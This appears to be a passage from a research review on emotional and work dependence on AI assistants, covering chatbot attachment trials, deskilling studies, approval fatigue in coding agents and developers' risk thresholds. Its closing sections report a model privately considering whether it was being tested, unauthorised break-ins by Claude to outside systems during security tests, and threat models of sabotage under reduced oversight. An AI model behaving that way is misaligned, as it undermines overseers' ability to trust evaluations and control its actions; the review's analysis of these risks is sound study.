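People who talked to a warm chatbot enjoyed it less as the weeks passed but became sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to other forms of dependence, in which people can go on wanting something they like less and less. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the scheduled ending may partly explain it.

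At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Some were probably being polite. Among 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, but the team had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

Users' attachment to the chatbot and their enjoyment of it both peaked at a moderate level of warmth. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway from the neutral version to that level, so a company that wanted to maximise attachment would not need to make its assistant much friendlier.

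The experiment also tested disclosure, the third step in the cycle. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional subjects and the other half discussed UK politics. In the first week, the first group was 4.2 points more comfortable sharing personal information than the second, and by the fourth week the gap had grown to 9.3 points. Talking about personal matters evidently makes it easier to reveal more.

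Warm chatbots raised people's mood by about 2.5 points just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. By the end of the month, they had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Averages can hide a group that does badly, so the team sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it were rising or falling. About 23% liked the chatbot less but felt sadder at parting from it. The team estimates that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The team put every participant into one of four groups, so some of the 23% are probably there because of ordinary variation in their answers.

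### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could talk for as long as they liked. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

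The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes:

- text
- a neutral, professional voice
- an engaging voice, which was more expressive and responsive

They also assigned one of three kinds of conversation:

- personal, with daily prompts such as reflecting on what the person was grateful for
- non-personal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology
- open-ended, on any subject the person chose

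Crossing the two gave nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers then measured four outcomes by questionnaire.

| Outcome | What it covers | Scale | First average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling alone or isolated | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the chatbot, and feeling a need for it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
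| Problematic use | Compulsive use that harms the rest of life | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever group they were in, ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and more problematic use.

The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025) reported small effects of mode and subject, including less loneliness and dependence among voice users than text users. That comparison held daily time constant, but the mode itself affected how long people talked: 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice. A text user and a voice user who both talk for six minutes a day may be different sorts of people, because six minutes is more than usual for text. Comparing them loses much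 of the benefit of random assignment.

The finding about heavy use has the same weakness, because the researchers assigned the mode and the subject at random, but not the amount of time. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week would probably talk to the chatbot more and also feel lonelier at the end of the month, even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this cannot account for what happened to them later. The results would look the same if heavy use did make people lonelier. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

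The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers did not measure emotional dependence until the end of the first week, so they could not detect any that had developed by then.

Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but Fang and colleagues did not. Kirk's trial had twice as many people and compared very warm chatbots with very cold ones, so it was more likely to detect a difference. The engaging and neutral voices in Fang's trial may have been too similar for a difference to show up in groups of 109 people.

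### Who the heavy users are

OpenAI's data suggest that most people do not use ChatGPT emotionally and that a small minority do so often. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotion, such as pet names or requests for support, in more than 3 million conversations. The abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website gives the number as more than 4 million. Nobody read the conversations, which protected users' privacy but made the classifiers' mistakes harder to find.

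The team focused on people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Of about 6,000 such people who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. The cycle would produce that increase, but so would a bad few months in someone's life.

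OpenAI also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from these heavy users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so it probably missed many people with little interest in the subject.

Some evidence suggests that the heaviest users were lonely to begin with. In the four-week trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotion in their conversations. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The study suggests that lonely people seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. However, it observed what people chose to do, so other changes in their lives could have affected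 both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

### A trial with a control group

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that personal chats can leave people worse off. The researchers randomly assigned half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual.

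By the end of the study, the people asked to chat were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant.

In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), their plan for the trial, the researchers wrote that daily chatbot conversations might help people sort out their feelings and reconnect with others, or might keep them dwelling on their problems and replace human company. The results fit the second possibility. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a chatbot may reinforce a person's grievances, leaving them less inclined to call a friend. Sycophantic assistants would make this more likely. The researchers did not see the conversations, though, so this explanation is a guess.

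The trial has three main weaknesses:

- The effects may be small. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically clear result could still be hard to notice in one person's life.
- The chatbot may not have been the cause. Anyone who has to think about their worries every day for a month might feel worse, with or without a chatbot. A group that wrote a daily journal, as in the student trial, would have helped to test this.
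- Most participants would not otherwise have held these conversations every day. People who seek out a companion because they have nobody else to talk to might respond differently.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

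OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of every million users are heavily attached to ChatGPT, and a detector catches 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,799 people (about 0.18% of users), 999 of them by mistake. It would also miss 200 attached users, and anyone whose attachment didn't show in what they typed.

*Who's in Charge?* used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic estimates that severe attachment occurs in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. Users with severe attachment may say that they don't know who they are without the assistant, while those with severe reliance cannot get through the day without it. The paper describes people who asked whether to shower or eat first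 and who worried about reaching their message limit.

These figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because one company counted users and the other counted conversations, and a single attached person may account for dozens of conversations. The model's ratings were also less precise than they may seem. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

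The two estimates cover only strong signs of attachment, and ordinary emotional use is much more common. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of the 2,028 UK adults in their trial, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. The daily users could become dependent if the cycle is real, though daily use alone is not dependence.

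Developers can reduce the risk to some extent. OpenAI says that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsuitable responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. For example, the model now reminds people who prefer it to humans that human relationships offer things it can't. OpenAI measured whether the model's answers followed the company's guidelines, not whether users became less dependent.

### When a service ends or changes hands

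People can lose an assistant they depend on when its developer replaces it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes GPT-5 as better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Some users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and OpenAI soon restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o.

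The protests show that some people were attached to a particular model, but not how many, since contented users had no reason to write in. Some protesters may have preferred GPT-4o for their work. OpenAI's earlier survey found that heavy users were slightly more distressed than others by changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. Making an assistant less likely to encourage dependence may therefore upset the people who already depend on it.

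Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over harm to young users before the company failed. One was from the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by families.

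Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*, the platform would have closed if no buyer had been willing to run it. In early December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of just over $32 million. Character.AI says the service will continue and users will keep their accounts, except under-18s, whose accounts and data will not transfer (Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). A Delaware court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

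Even if the service survives, users have little say over who owns what they told it. The chats include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters that posed as therapists. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale. They pointed out that Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder, that its investors were undisclosed, and that the contract did not oblige it to honour existing privacy promises or requests to delete data.

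Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. If dependence grows with time spent, the trials may have missed most of it, and it would be unethical to assign people to two hours a day with a companion chatbot to find out.

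## How practical dependence grows at work and in learning

People can come to need an assistant for their work without feeling any attachment to it. Their skills may fade or never form, they may check its work less as they trust it more, or their employer may get rid of the people and routines that did the job without AI. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an expert who has lost no skill may stop checking the assistant's work, and a company may stop hiring trainees while its senior staff still check everything.

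Only a minority of workers use AI often enough for dependence to have gone far. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to surveys tracked in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, the figures were 10%, 23% and 45% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use reached 44% in technology but only 8% to 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup lists. Dependence has gone furthest among programmers, and much of the evidence comes from them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

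### How a better assistant can let more errors through

The number of errors that reach the finished work depends on the user as well as the assistant:

errors that get through = errors made × (1 − share of work checked × share of errors caught when checking)

In this invented example, each row describes 100 pieces of work.

| Situation | Errors made | Work checked | Errors caught when checking | Errors that get through |
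|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 10 | All | 80% | 2 |
| Better assistant, user checks less | 5 | Half | 80% | 3 |
| Better assistant, user checks less and has lost skill | 5 | Half | 60% | 3.5 |
| Better assistant, user checks everything but has lost skill | 5 | All | 60% | 2 |
| Much better assistant, no checking | 1 | None | – | 1 |

The better assistant makes half as many errors, but one more gets through because the user checks less of its work. To let through no more errors than before, the user would have to check at least three-quarters of the work. Checking less also saves time, which may be worth an extra error if errors do little harm.

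The example assumes that the user picks the half to check at random. A user skilled enough to know where mistakes were likely, and who therefore checked the half with four of the five errors, would let only 1.8 through.

### Skills that never form

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learn when an assistant helps them with something new. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

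According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large for so short a session. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance.

The biggest gap was on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how the library works. If so, people who used the assistant got less practice in the skill they most need for checking its code.

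People used the assistant in very different ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
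| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm answers | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without the assistant. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

Comparing people who chose to use an assistant in different ways can be misleading, as the fractions trial by Liu and colleagues shows. People who mostly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% of those who asked for hints and 77% of those who never had an assistant. But people who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant doesn't improve someone's fractions, so some of these differences must come from differences between the people who made each choice, even though the groups had similar scores beforehand.

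Experiments that assign the type of help are more convincing. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it. A version designed to guide students reduced the harm but did not remove it. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), users of a system built for teaching learned 0.56 standard deviations more in the short term than users of a plain assistant. The interval runs from 0.10 to 1.05, so the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to very large.

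Using a tool that writes code does not always lead to this skill loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who learned with a code generator did at least as well a week later as those who learned without one. They had to modify code by hand during training, which may have given them enough practice.

Shen and Tamkin's session lasted about an hour, while professional skills take months or years to develop, and no participant needed Trio for their job. They tested a chat assistant, and they expect agents to do more harm because agents require less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let people finish tasks without understanding the code, which supports this expectation.

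People who rely on help may also seem more skilled than they are. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They improved over the session, but at the end those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Those who had asked for help were faster with the AI than they later were alone. A manager who sees only assisted work could therefore overestimate an employee's skill.

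### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The evidence that AI erodes established skills is much weaker. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, gives the usual explanation, that people who hand over a task have fewer chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they know.

The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The system ran only on some days, so the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which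 doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Lost skill is not a very likely explanation either. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time cannot explain the result because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. That argument also counts against the idea that AI eroded them so quickly. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a change in effort rather than skill.

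The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may miss more. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

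In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could explain this if they lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be chance, or the AI may not have made up for the doctors' reduced attention.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, found that detection without AI held steady over three years at one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 matched patients. The study was also observational, and a single centre may have had unusually careful doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

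*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which an organisation would give its teams an AI tool in random order and test how well people detect errors without it. Comparing teams on the same date would separate the tool's effect from that of a busy season or a change in patients. A second experiment could give some teams extra practice to see whether that prevents the decline.

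### Checking less as trust grows

Coding agents provide better data on how users check AI, because the software records what users approve. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running commands that might cause harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

That figure alone does not prove that users are careless. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they evidently scrutinise some of its work.

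An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the formula above, these rates would mean catching 5 to 17 errors in every 100, instead of 80.

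The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone protecting a real project. That could explain the low overall rate, but not why it fell as sessions went on. Repetition probably explains the fall, though people who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start.

About 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval requests. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than approving every step, but the figures don't measure whether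 they catch more errors this way. The differences may also arise because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it for 750 sessions.

Anthropic responded by handing most of the checking to another AI system. In its "auto mode", a classifier examines each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic benefits when agents run longer without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss because of that interest.

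The change improves safety on average but leaves users with less practice at deciding which actions to allow. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. These may be the hardest decisions, and the user will have had little recent experience making them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

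### Reluctance to work without AI

People may keep their skills and still refuse to work without AI. In an experiment with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each of more than 800 tasks. Some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and another finished none of those tasks.

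METR found that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% less among new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings are larger because developers withheld the tasks on which AI would help most. Studies of dependence will have the same problem, since the people who depend most on AI are the least willing to take part without it.

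In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The participants were paid online workers with a reason to finish quickly, so they may have used AI more for convenience than out of need.

A sudden loss of access, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, avoids the problem of relying on volunteers because nobody can opt out. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of the ban that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of work by Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub, though less experienced users improved. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study, with 36,000 users, and adds that experienced developers became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging.

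This is some evidence that people could manage without ChatGPT in 2023, but they had used it for only a few months, and it could not do whole projects for them. The result is weak evidence about someone who now spends 20 hours a week with an agent. Outages are a weaker test than a ban, because people can put off their work until the service returns. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers experienced losing access. Diaries record frustration better than they measure how much worse the work became.

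### When organisations drop the alternative

Employees can keep a skill by practising it, but only if the job still exists. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites an analysis of US payroll data by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% lower in September 2025 than at its peak in late 2022. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, the relative decline was 16% after the economists allowed for shocks to individual firms.

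The timing matches the launch of ChatGPT, but technology companies were also cutting back at the time after a hiring boom. The 16% figure partly addresses this objection because it comes from comparing occupations within firms, but the most exposed occupations may have been the ones that had grown too fast.

The review argues that companies that stop hiring junior developers will have no senior ones in five to ten years, just as they need more people who can check AI's work. Each company may be acting sensibly by saving the cost of training and hoping to hire experienced people from elsewhere, but if most companies do this, there will be few to hire. The prediction could be wrong if agents become reliable enough to need little checking, or if companies find other ways to train people. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a study of a programme that introduces newcomers to open-source software,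 argues that generative AI has disrupted that route too and made mentors more important.

Organisations can also preserve a skill by making people practise it, as aviation has tried to do. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a regulator encouraged practice but did not measure it, so we cannot tell from aviation how much practice is enough.

### When giving up a skill is harmless

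People have long relied on tools for skills they once practiced themselves, as programmers did with assembly code. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is hopeful about AI in medicine, where it could take over documentation, billing and scheduling, but warns that doctors who rely on it early in their careers may never acquire essential clinical skills.

Most programmers could safely forget assembly code because compilers almost never get it wrong. An AI assistant's mistakes can look just like its correct work, and finding them may take the skill that the user has handed over. Forgetting how to format a bibliography does little harm, because errors are easy to see and fix. It is more serious for a doctor to lose the ability to find adenomas without AI, because a missed one may go unnoticed until it has become cancer.

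A forgotten skill is also a bigger problem when the work is urgent. An accountant whose software fails can usually wait a day, but a hospital or power company may have to act at once with whoever is on duty. The loss matters less while other people still have the skill, but if a whole profession uses the same few assistants, its members may lose a skill at about the same time and miss the same mistakes.

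An assistant can eventually become reliable enough that checking its work is unnecessary. In the last row of the invented example, an assistant that makes one error in 100 does better unchecked than the older one did with a careful user. But that comparison counts all errors equally. If the one remaining error deletes a company's customer records and the two it replaced were spelling mistakes, the user was better off with the older assistant.

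## What this means for risk assessment

Developers' formal assessments mostly measure what a model can do in a short list of fields. Spillover can give a model dangerous abilities in other fields, and users' growing dependence on a model can raise its risk even if the model has not changed.

### How a developer judges a new model

A developer usually chooses some threat models, sets a capability threshold for each, tests the new model against them and compares it with earlier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two are CB-1 and CB-2, the chemical and biological weapons thresholds described earlier. Another covers cases where a misaligned system, meaning one that acts on goals its developer did not intend, could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The last covers cases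 where AI could do the work of large, top research teams, or speed it up dramatically, in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but crossing a threshold no longer commits the company to reaching the level of safety it recommends.

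Since October 2024, Anthropic has not tied these decisions to particular tests, because a test chosen in advance may miss a new danger. Its staff instead argue from all the evidence, which leaves more to their judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's latest assessment, reports that by August its best task-based tests of research ability could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

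An assessment can reach the right conclusion from weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field supported it.

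Comparison with earlier models matters most for propensities, which are hard to test directly. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that the model probably had no hidden harmful goals, because it was trained in broadly similar ways to earlier models that people had used heavily without seeing signs of such goals. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up from Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been from their predecessors. Experience with old models is therefore least informative just after a jump in ability, when developers most need reassurance.

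### Which dangers have thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* work in much the same way. OpenAI has two levels for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

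| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misaligned systems | Threshold, partly about use | Research topic | Exploratory threshold |
| Manipulating people | None | None | Threshold |

Anthropic tests its models' security skills and blocks most exploit writing. But its policy sets no threshold for security, the field with the clearest case of spillover so far, so its decisions there rest on separate rules that it can change more easily.

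### Abilities from outside the list

A developer could respond to spillover by testing a model in every dangerous field, regardless of what the model was trained for. Anthropic did this with Opus 5 and discovered how good the model was at writing exploits, even though Anthropic had left security tasks out of its training. The method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and only if the tests get the model to try, as Mythos Preview's slow start on AES showed.

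Another problem with tests of conduct is that a model may behave differently when it detects one. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. This happened most often in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown.

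Another approach is to run one general capability index on every new model and start a full assessment when the score rises by a fixed amount. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to guess which ability will appear, but it misses narrow jumps. A trigger set at five points on Anthropic's index would not have distinguished Opus 4.8 from Mythos Preview, despite the wide gap between them in exploit writing. A separate security index, like the one that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, would have shown the difference, but someone has to choose the field before building the index.

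Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much a trigger of this kind depends on the method. One way to cross it is for AI to make two years' normal progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. For example, if computing and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times, the combined gain would have to be about 81 times.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring how much AI progress there had sped up. Its team studied scores for released and unreleased models, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's main estimate, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before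 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

The threshold of 2 lies inside the 95% interval, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models, as its policy allows, not on what it has observed from current ones.

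Outsiders can check only part of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on one reviewer's reading of evidence that nobody else can examine.

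A developer can also keep testing after release. People find better prompts and harnesses for a model over time, and developers update models without renaming them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that staged release and live monitoring should become the main form of control. They point out that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wide internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards.

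Later checks come too late for harm that has already happened, and no developer can recall an open-weight model. Later checks also miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for break-ins by Claude to real outside systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer lapse, in which the company's biological weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months.

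Each approach covers some of what the others miss, so a developer would do best to test every listed field at each release, look more closely when a general index jumps, and test again whenever the harness changes. It should still run the tests when the index rises only slightly.

### Reliance as a condition of risk

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how people use the model. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. The policy's column of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold".

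Anthropic judges this danger by asking whether a model would attempt sabotage and whether the attempt would succeed. Its *Alignment Risk Update* explains that the risk depends partly on how people use the model. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if people reviewed and reworked everything a model did, but the risk would be higher if models routinely handled large technical jobs with little human oversight, as senior employees do.

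In this invented example, a company's agent writes changes to critical software, using the same model in each of two years. One change in 10,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes they look at.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that staff review | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful changes per month | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share that slip through | 28% | 60% |
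| Harmful changes that slip through per month | 0.028 | 0.6 |

At the first year's rate, one harmful change slips through about every three years. At the second year's rate, one slips through about every 50 days. The risk is 21 times as high, although every test of the model would give the same result. Heavier use accounts for ten of the 21, and less checking accounts for the rest. A model that was deliberately hiding something would not cause harm at a steady rate, so the example fits careless behaviour better than scheming.

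Reliance on Claude inside Anthropic has grown quickly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's scale for rating how much of its AI development work AI does, from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a short instruction under human oversight. Anthropic introduced several stronger models between February and August, so the increase reflects greater ability as well as greater reliance.

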